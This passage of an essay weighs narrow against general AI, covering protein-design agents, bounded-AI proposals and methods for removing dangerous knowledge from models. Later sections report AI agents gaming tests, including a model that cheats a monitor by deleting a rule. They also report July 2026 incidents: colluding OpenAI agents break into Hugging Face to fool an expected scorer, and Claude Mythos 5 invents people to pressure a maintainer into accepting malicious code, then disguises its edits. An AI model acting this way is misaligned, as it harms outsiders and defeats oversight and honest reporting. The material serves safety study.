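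DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, which doesn't surprise Moult, because the company had done what it set out to do. But the problem it solved was limited. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. CASP calls complexes of antibodies and their targets a major failure area, and suspects that accuracy has plateaued.

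A prediction for one chain can also mislead. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes a slime-mould protein that seemed to have no fixed shape when modelled alone. When researchers modelled two copies together, the chains intertwined and each supplied half of a stable fold.

AlphaFold cannot choose a protein worth studying, plan an experiment or follow a request in English. Much of its safety comes from these gaps, but they also leave the rest of the work to someone else.

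### What narrow tools could do for a strawberry

The plan for growing two identical strawberries included cells that divide only in response to light. To make them, biologists might need a protein that changes shape in light and triggers cell division. They could use single-purpose programs to propose sequences for such a protein, and a structure predictor to discard those unlikely to fold. But the protein would need at least two shapes, and predictors are weak at predicting multiple shapes for one protein, so laboratories would still have to test many candidates.

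The plan also involves cutting the genome down to a minimum, which requires predicting what a cell will do without a given gene. The tools are much less accurate at this. *AssayBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems predict which genes will matter in a laboratory screen. When an ensemble of language models picked the 100 most likely genes for each screen, only about 22 were right on average.

Even with better tools, somebody would have to decide which protein to design, notice when a batch of fruit had failed and revise the plan. A general AI can already do this type of work on a smaller problem. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, had two versions of Anthropic's Claude design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude received the names of 16 targets, a 16,000-word guide and a computing budget. It then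 worked without human input into any design decision:

1. It researched each target and chose where on the surface a binder should attach.
2. It installed open-source programs that each do one job, such as generating a backbone, writing a sequence for it or predicting the resulting structure.
3. It ran these programs, scored the candidates and improved the best ones.
4. It returned 30 ranked designs for each target.

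Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. One target gave no usable measurements. Claude found binders for 14 of the other 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs for them (27 per cent) worked. For one target, an earlier open competition had produced 9 binders from 245 designs, while Claude produced 28 from 90.

Every protein program in this experiment was narrow, but Claude was a general-purpose system. Only about a third of the guide dealt with science and scientific tools. The rest explained how to pace spending from the budget, delegate to other copies of Claude, check their results and keep a project running for up to two days. Those skills would be useful in almost any project, including dangerous ones.

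### Services, tools and bounded systems

Several writers have proposed building many systems like AlphaFold instead of one general agent. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that researchers have wrongly pictured superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals. AI development mostly produces systems that perform particular tasks, and Drexler calls these systems services. One service could translate, another could do engineering design, and others could develop new services on request. Together they might do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, although none of them would have to be one.

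Drexler allows a service to have broad knowledge. A translation system improves as it learns more about the world, but its job is still to translate. It is narrow in its task and output, whereas AlphaFold is also narrow in what it knows. If a translator with superhuman knowledge went wrong, it could do far more harm than a faulty structure predictor, so people would have to rely more on its training and on limits to what it can reach.

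The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for tighter restrictions in *Keep the Future Human*. He describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability.

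In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre answers the worry that people would lose too much by saying he expects "Tool AI" to bring almost everything they want. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and considers this a real loss. If a tool acts by itself, he wants a guarantee, consisting of the probability that it will leave its permitted scope and a reason to believe that number. AlphaFold hardly needs such a guarantee because it takes no actions.

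In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz looks for systems capable enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence, but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold is the proof of concept. Designers of any system should ask how large its effects could be and whether people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its field of work.

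The proposal works best where useful skills are easy to separate from dangerous ones. Mateusz considers them hard to separate in many fields, including medical research, and rules out automating AI safety research as a whole because people don't understand it well enough to set the limits. An acceptable laboratory assistant could search for drugs and test them on cells, but a person or an ordinary program would have to approve each experiment. It should not be good at modelling human psychology or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere, whereas Claude, which already does a similar job, is good at both psychology and computing.

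Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) favour specialist systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* because they expect specialists to perform better. They give two main reasons: no learning method is best for every possible problem (the "No Free Lunch" theorem), and unrelated tasks learned by one network can compete for its capacity, so that progress on one undoes progress on another. They therefore doubt that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either task, unless it contained separate specialists.

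The theorem is weaker support than it may seem, because it covers countless problems that have no pattern and that nobody needs to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help. They also accept that methods relying on more computing power tend to beat those relying on expert knowledge, but they think a system that needs no expert knowledge of proteins still gains from specializing in them.

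Their goal is less reassuring for safety, because they want AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do. Each specialized AI might be narrow, but a system that could produce them so readily would be general in Aguirre's sense. If it also chose which ones to produce, it would be autonomous.

More than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed to a set of AI safety research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They used Aguirre's three properties to sort systems by risk. They consider AlphaFold easy to control because it has only intelligence, and a robotic lawnmower because it has only autonomy. They think even a self-driving car better than any human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping control because it would lack generality, though it could still crash. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control. The experts recommend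 research on restricting what agents can affect, removing dangerous skills, and using less intelligent systems where those are good enough, but they warn that such methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

### When narrow parts make a general whole

One objection to these proposals is that enough narrow services, once connected, would amount to a general agent. Drexler replies that a group of systems need not pursue a single goal, even if each member does. Separate services can compete and check each other's work, and he thinks collusion between them would be easy to disrupt. Aguirre accepts that a combined system may be highly general and capable, but wants people to be able to monitor and understand how its parts work together.

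Whether these replies succeed depends on what connects the parts. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a Chinese team that took first place in several categories at the latest CASP. Its system runs several prediction engines side by side, assesses their results and selects the best. The combined system is as narrow as its parts, since it still turns sequences into structures. A fixed procedure is enough to connect the engines because the steps are the same for every protein.

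Open-ended research is different because each result can change the plan. In the binder experiment, Claude worked as a general agent that decided what to do next, with access to email, online storage and a workplace messaging service. People chose the targets, and no protein was made until they ordered it, so they controlled the step that affected the physical world. But they did not choose or edit the designs before ordering them. They could have checked each of Claude's decisions, but much of its value was that they didn't have to.

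Drexler partly acknowledges this danger. He writes in his report that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging from services, and that good services could make dangerous agents easier to build. So for a task as open-ended as the strawberry task, narrow tools may reduce how much a general planner has to know about biology, but they do not remove the need for a planner. If people do the planning, the work stays safer but may take much longer.

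### Problems without an archive of answers

AlphaFold's success may also be hard to repeat, since few problems come with so many solved examples. Protein structure prediction depends heavily on data. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, tested a predictor called OpenDDE on 334 proteins. Its average TM-score was 0.938 with an alignment of related sequences and 0.438 without one. ESMFold, which needs no alignment because it has already learned from a huge number of sequences, averaged 0.869. Its average fell to 0.820 on the 128 proteins with no close relative in a large collection of known and predicted structures.

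The strawberry task has no comparable archive. Nobody has recorded how millions of cells in a growing fruit respond to different patterns of light, and collecting that data would require growing a great deal of fruit. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security organisation NTI, calls data a critical bottleneck for AI in biology and notes that scientists still collect most data in conventional ways that aren't designed to improve models.

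That leaves room for improvement, because governments or companies could pay for the data a narrow system needs. In some fields a system can also produce its own data, as Go programs do by playing against themselves. But this requires a quick and reliable way to judge the results, and trials on patients are slow however much money is available.

### General models against specialists

Developers may lose interest in narrow systems if general ones do the same work better. In biology, some comparisons from 2025 and 2026 favor general systems and others favor narrow ones.

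| Task | General models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Folding proteins (TM-score) | 0.15 to 0.22 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Predicting protein fluorescence (score) | 78.1 | 2.6 |
| Predicting enzyme function (score) | 72.7 | 19.8 |
| Predicting which genes matter in a screen | ahead | behind |

Liu and colleagues asked recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools. All four did only slightly better than a random chain, which scored about 0.14, while the specialist model ESMFold did far better. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a review, also reports that specialist models clearly outperform general ones at predicting structure and modelling gene activity, though the general models it discusses are much older.

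The next two rows are from *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which compares a very large general model with a biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model did much better, but it was also bigger, so its size may explain the result more than its generality does. In *AssayBench*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 beat models and agents built for biology at predicting genes. On the newest screens, the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 fell more than those of a small specialised network, which suggests that some of their lead came from having read about the older screens.

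General models have also started to read protein sequences directly. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that these models identify the parts and functions of proteins far more often than chance. The study did not compare them with specialised tools, and the models' wrong answers were as confident as their correct ones.

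So far, general models seem strongest where written knowledge and reasoning help, and weakest where the answer is a long list of precise numbers. Liu and colleagues tried to make one system good at both by training a language model on proteins and attaching a specialised folding program. The combined system did about as well as a similar one without the language model on proteins of 100 to 299 amino acids, but worse on proteins of 300 to 600. Its accuracy on a general test fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent. This modestly supports Goldfeder and colleagues, since adding a speciality reduced general accuracy and the language model did not improve the folding.

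The small-task reply requires only that a narrow system be good enough for the task, even if better systems are available. Competition makes this harder to rely on, because a company that can get better results from a general agent, or the same results with fewer staff, has a reason to choose the agent unless the law forbids it or customers object.

### Misuse

Even a system that stays within its task can help someone do harm. A program that designs proteins to fit a target has a value footprint close to zero, so it cannot distinguish a user who wants to block a disease from a user who wants to cause one. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to make the general point that a tool with no aims of its own can still be dangerous.

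General models can at least refuse a task. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether language models can operate specialised protein-design tools, partly on tasks involving variants of viruses. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task, presumably because their developers had trained them to avoid work with possible harmful uses. Other models did many of the tasks well. The specialised tools cannot refuse, and anyone can download the ones Claude used to design binders, so people have to provide the safeguards. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer has asked for.

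## Removing dangerous knowledge from a general model

A general model that refuses a dangerous request may still contain the knowledge needed to carry it out, and people keep finding ways around refusals. A model without that knowledge would be safer. It could keep the broad skills that let Claude design proteins but be as unable to do some tasks as AlphaFold is. Whether developers can build such a model depends on how easily they can separate one skill from another.

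### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, that nobody can build a system that can drive only red cars, because every method of driving red cars also works on blue ones. Training tends to find general methods first. A method that failed on blue cars would need an extra part that checked the colour and drove badly if the car was blue.

This generality also makes a system useful. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive and dangerous, so an AI that builds it must apply what it learned on cheaper and safer problems to a task outside its training.

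Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that a general AI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't set the two at different levels. An AI may also have no distinct "drive" or "emotion" to remove, which some people have suggested doing to curb its ambitions. Designers first have to learn which of its abilities are naturally separate.

Red and blue cars are an extreme case, because colour makes no difference to driving. Facts are easier to separate, because someone who knows the capital of Peru can't use it to work out the capital of Chad. Most dangerous projects require both general skill and particular facts, so developers might prevent some of them by removing only the facts.

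### An AI that cannot model minds

The behaviorist genie, an AI that models minds only in approved ways, is a much more ambitious restriction. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* calls it "one of fairly few open candidates" for a limit that makes an AI safer without making it useless. Such an AI would be poorly equipped to manipulate people, would find it harder to improve itself, and wouldn't simulate people so closely that the simulations might be conscious.

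Arbital describes two ways to build an AI that limits how it models minds. The AI could detect when a problem was about to require a model of a mind, and switch to a simple model that its designers had approved. Or the designers could use only algorithms they understood, prevent the AI from improving itself, and give it little ability to model people. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the AI considered it, but they couldn't keep up if it proposed one every second.

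The AI would also have to recognise every problem that involves people indirectly. Forecasting electricity demand, for instance, means predicting when people will cook dinner. An AI that barely understands minds would also be poor at working out what users meant by their orders. A commenter under the article doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety. The commenter also thinks that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something deeper is wrong with it.

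Language models are an unpromising starting point for a behaviorist genie because they learn from text that people wrote, much of it about people. Most experiments have tried to remove something easier, such as knowledge of an academic subject.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A language model learns by predicting the text it is trained on, so the simplest way to keep it from learning about a subject is to leave out the text about that subject.

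O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The filter worked as follows:

1. Another language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A simple program searched the training documents for those terms. About 92 per cent contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
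3. The strong version of the filter discarded all the rest.
4. A weaker version gave some documents a second chance. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them.

Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The researchers tested the filtered models with harmless questions on closely related biology. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

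The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge as models whose developers had suppressed it after training. Suppression tends to hide the knowledge without removing it from the network. In the research priorities from the 2026 Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe curating training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

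Discarding whole documents is crude, because a harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. The researchers filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. During training, the researchers either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

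The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much computing power an ordinary model needed to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. An ordinary model could match the largest token-filtered model with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers filtered whole documents instead, it needed about a thirtieth. Both filtering methods worked better on larger models.

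On questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. One generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered the models' scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. The researchers could therefore remove most medical knowledge while keeping most knowledge of biology, even though the two fields overlap heavily.

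A model may not need to know about a danger in order to avoid it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, those that had seen blanks in place of medical text learned this better than an unfiltered model did. They may have learned to refuse unfamiliar subjects. They were bad at telling one missing subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so developers would struggle to set different rules for each.

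A model with 1.8 billion parameters is too small to work out much medicine from biology by itself. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. If so, filtering would stop becoming more effective as models grow.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filters miss some dangerous material, and they also take knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method of the same name that deals with both problems. The model learns the dangerous subject in a part of the network that developers can later remove.

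After a model predicts a piece of text, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction. These calculations form the gradient, and the program adjusts the parameters accordingly. Gradient routing blocks some of the adjustments, depending on what the text is about. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking, partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia:

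1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, the whole network made the predictions, but the program adjusted only the reserved part.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. The remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way.
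5. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

The method can handle unlabelled biology articles. By the time the model trains on one, the reserved part is already good at biology and helps to predict the text, which leaves fewer errors for the rest of the network to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single internal channel, but the channel also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

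Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine knowledge of Spanish to one part of the network, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter with the same missing labels would have let all 144 million tokens into the training data.

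On Wikipedia, the masked model became worse at predicting biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It was even worse than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science, yet it kept more knowledge of the last three subjects. The masked model needed about 5 per cent more computing power to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so they don't know how far the masking would reduce a practical skill.

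Removing dangerous knowledge can also damage a model's other knowledge. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the virology part of a 700-million-parameter model, its prediction error rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little further training repaired most of the general damage. After an attempt to restore the virology, error remained 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above on ordinary text.

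In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would require training a new model for each. The modular model matched separately filtered models at both keeping and removing knowledge of a subject. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, removal was more effective in larger models.

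Another of their experiments illustrates the red-car argument. They trained a small model on children's stories, with modules for four topics, and compared it with separately filtered models. A model scores 1 if it predicts stories as well as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 if it predicts them only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

| Stories | Filtered model | Modular model |
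|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| A topic the researchers kept (aliens) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A topic they removed (deadlines) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The filtered model had never trained on the stories about deadlines, but it still predicted them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65 per cent of its training. Most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline also helps it predict any other story. More of the knowledge needed for virology is specific to the subject, so removal takes away more of it.

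### Keeping one skill and discarding the rest

Developers could instead try to keep one skill and remove everything else. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) first asked whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data alone.

The networks read strings of ones and zeros. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to decide whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. In the hard task, it had to decide this for all 16 positions together. Of 40 networks trained on the hard task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 learned it.

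The easy tasks probably helped because they are steps in the hard one. Suppose the numbers of ones in the four groups are 3, 2, 1 and 1. A network that has learned the easy tasks can label the groups odd, even, odd and odd. Three labels are odd, and three is an odd number, so the total (seven) must be odd. A network trained only on the hard task has to learn the whole pattern at once.

So a system may need broad training even for a narrow job. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their task is contrived and that some skills depend little on others. Self-driving cars, for example, don't have to learn from large amounts of text.

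They then tried pruning, which removes the units that matter least to the skill they want to keep. In networks that had learned two separate hard tasks, pruning to keep one often left part of the other behind, because the tasks shared units. Pruning removed the other task completely when the researchers first trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed unneeded units towards zero.

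Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, removing units at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. This supports Arbital's claim about modules, since the method found no distinct set of Python units. They didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its other skills, so they didn't show that it had become narrower.

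Together with the routing experiments, this suggests that networks don't normally sort their knowledge by subject, but that developers can train them to. How far this can go may depend on what general intelligence is. If it is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want to a narrow system. Michaud and colleagues point out that if it is closer to a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

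### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can also change a general model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They asked the trained model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people.

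The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The model may have learned to behave like someone who would secretly sabotage a user's work.

This is a problem for the small-task reply, because training a general model for one bounded job may also change how it behaves outside that job. Later work found similar effects from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that reward hacking could lead to deception, research sabotage and cyberattacks.

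They also tried to remove the habit with gradient routing. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its answer and the program that tested the answer, so it could cheat by changing the test. An automatic monitor detected when the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but missed subtler cheats, such as deleting the rule that each number could be used only once.

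When the researchers penalised every cheat the monitor caught, the model stopped using that trick and deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of its attempts instead. Anyone who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. Their own method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged:

1. The researchers add two sets of new units to the network, one to keep and one to discard.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, the training program adjusts only the set to be discarded.
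3. If it doesn't, the program adjusts both sets.
4. Meanwhile, the model practises other programming problems, on which it can't cheat, with only the set to be kept switched on.
5. After training, the researchers delete the other set.

Before the deletion, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the start. When the researchers deleted the same units without first routing anything to them, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time.

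This is encouraging because filtering seems to work badly on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without any special knowledge. GRAFT did remove a tendency, and its researchers got a similar result with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on records of coding agents, some of which had cheated. But both tests involved forms of cheating that a monitor could sometimes recognise.

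### Planning, persuasion and missing facts

Planning would be much harder to flag. Recipes, proofs and travel guides all contain plans, and so do most good answers to difficult questions. If developers routed all this text to a removable module, the remaining model would be of little use. Persuasion poses the same problem because it appears in advertisements, job applications and most arguments. Rathi and Radford concede that even their medical filter identifies text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches the skill.

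Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. To build a behaviorist genie, developers would have to confine nearly everything that teaches a model about people, including novels, history and most news. None of these experiments tried to confine that much, and doing so would leave something like Hubinger's science-only STEM AI.

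A model may also look up facts it never learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same passage without a model's help. Their point matters less if the worry is an AI agent acting by itself, because the agent can do the searching. A company could also put this ability to good use by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

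An intelligent enough model might also rediscover what its developers removed. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers how much this would help an AI. He represents an agent's effect on the world as

IKC + KC + C,

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, meaning what the agent is able and permitted to do. Each runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has *I* = 0.9, *K* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.5, which gives a total of 1.26. Cutting its knowledge to 0.1 lowers the total to about 0.6, whereas cutting its control to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.25. The formula is only a rough scheme, but it captures why ignorance is a weak safeguard for an agent with wide access. The final *C* remains however little the agent knows.

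Luuk also simulated agents that had to make discoveries by experiment. Even an agent that always chose the most promising experiment needed 902 units of time in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. The assumption is reasonable for biology, where cells need time to grow and a model can't run an experiment without a laboratory. Removing knowledge of virology could therefore delay a model considerably, but removing knowledge of cybersecurity would probably delay it much less, because a model that can write and run programs can test an idea in seconds.

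## General agents that overstepped a bounded test

Because an agent may recover knowledge that its developers removed, people also need it to keep to its task. In each of two cybersecurity tests in July 2026, some general agents attacked people or companies that had nothing to do with the test. Neither test was planned to study this behavior. Both were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must retrieve one protected piece of data, the flag, from a particular system. Few tasks for a general agent are more bounded, since the agent seeks one item in one place, a program can check the answer, and the work ends when the agent submits the flag.

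### A check that did not exist

In the first test, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents attempt ExploitGym, a collection of such exercises. Each agent had to get its flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a piece of software, and its instructions made clear that any other route would count as a failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. They analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

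Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that nobody could exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the programs through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but one agent with an impossible exercise found a place to leave messages for others. In five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also examine how they got the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check. As METR understands it, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

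This led them to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, where they hoped to find records that would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 of the agents joined a break-in that reached private databases and code. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and about 60 as motivated mainly by understanding the scorer. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, but they think the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers, because many agents were already sure that their exercise had no answer.

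In the sample that METR examined, the agents often wrote that the attack was outside what the user had authorised. One acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. No agent alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

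Agents also began working on more than their own exercises. Some risked or gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others, and one did so with a very large budget left. They may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. Each agent had a bounded task, but together they took on an open-ended project that nobody had assigned. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

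### Real people outside a simulated network

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents look for a flag inside a simulated network. It gave them access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents took no action outside the exercise in 112 of them, but took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations in the other ten.

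Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

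The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because only human vigilance prevented it. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers the behaviour severe.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent went outside the exercise despite having the instructions needed to solve it properly.

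### A narrow goal with open means

As far as anyone can tell, the agents in both tests were only trying to pass. The flag gave them a narrow goal but did not limit how they pursued it, just as asking for two strawberries does not rule out building a fortress around them.

OpenAI's agents kept going because they thought they had not succeeded yet, whereas the broomstick keeps pouring after it has succeeded. A satisficer would also keep going if no permitted plan reached its threshold, because it would search until it found a forbidden plan that did. Lowering an agent's ambitions is therefore not enough if the task turns out to be impossible, because the agent must also stop and report that it failed.

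AISI now plans to check that its exercises can be solved by the intended route. People can check this for an exercise they designed, but not for a problem they have never solved. Someone who asks an AI for two identical strawberries, for example, cannot promise that a permitted method exists. The most valuable tasks would therefore often put an agent in the same position that led to overstepping here.

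OpenAI's instructions did restrict the means by allowing only one flaw. Many agents treated this rule as a fact about the scorer and looked for ways to appear to follow it. If an agent follows a rule only for its score, the rule protects people only where the scorer can detect violations. OpenAI could have removed the motive for this particular attack by publishing the scoring rules, as Lean does for proofs, but the agents would have been just as willing to break into other people's systems when they saw a use for it.

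### What Mythos 5 said when asked

While it worked, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it honestly believed this, its mistake was about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI:

1. They took the record of the most serious run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary, as agents routinely do on long tasks.
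2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.
3. They let the model continue from this summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the exercise.

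With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack, or preparations for one, in all 25 trials. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

A direct order stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 trials, whereas information about the harm had stopped it in none. This gives some support to the small-task reply, because it suggests that stating a limit works better than relying on a model to infer one. But a 12 per cent failure rate after an explicit prohibition is far too high for a powerful system.

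Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models, all from Anthropic.

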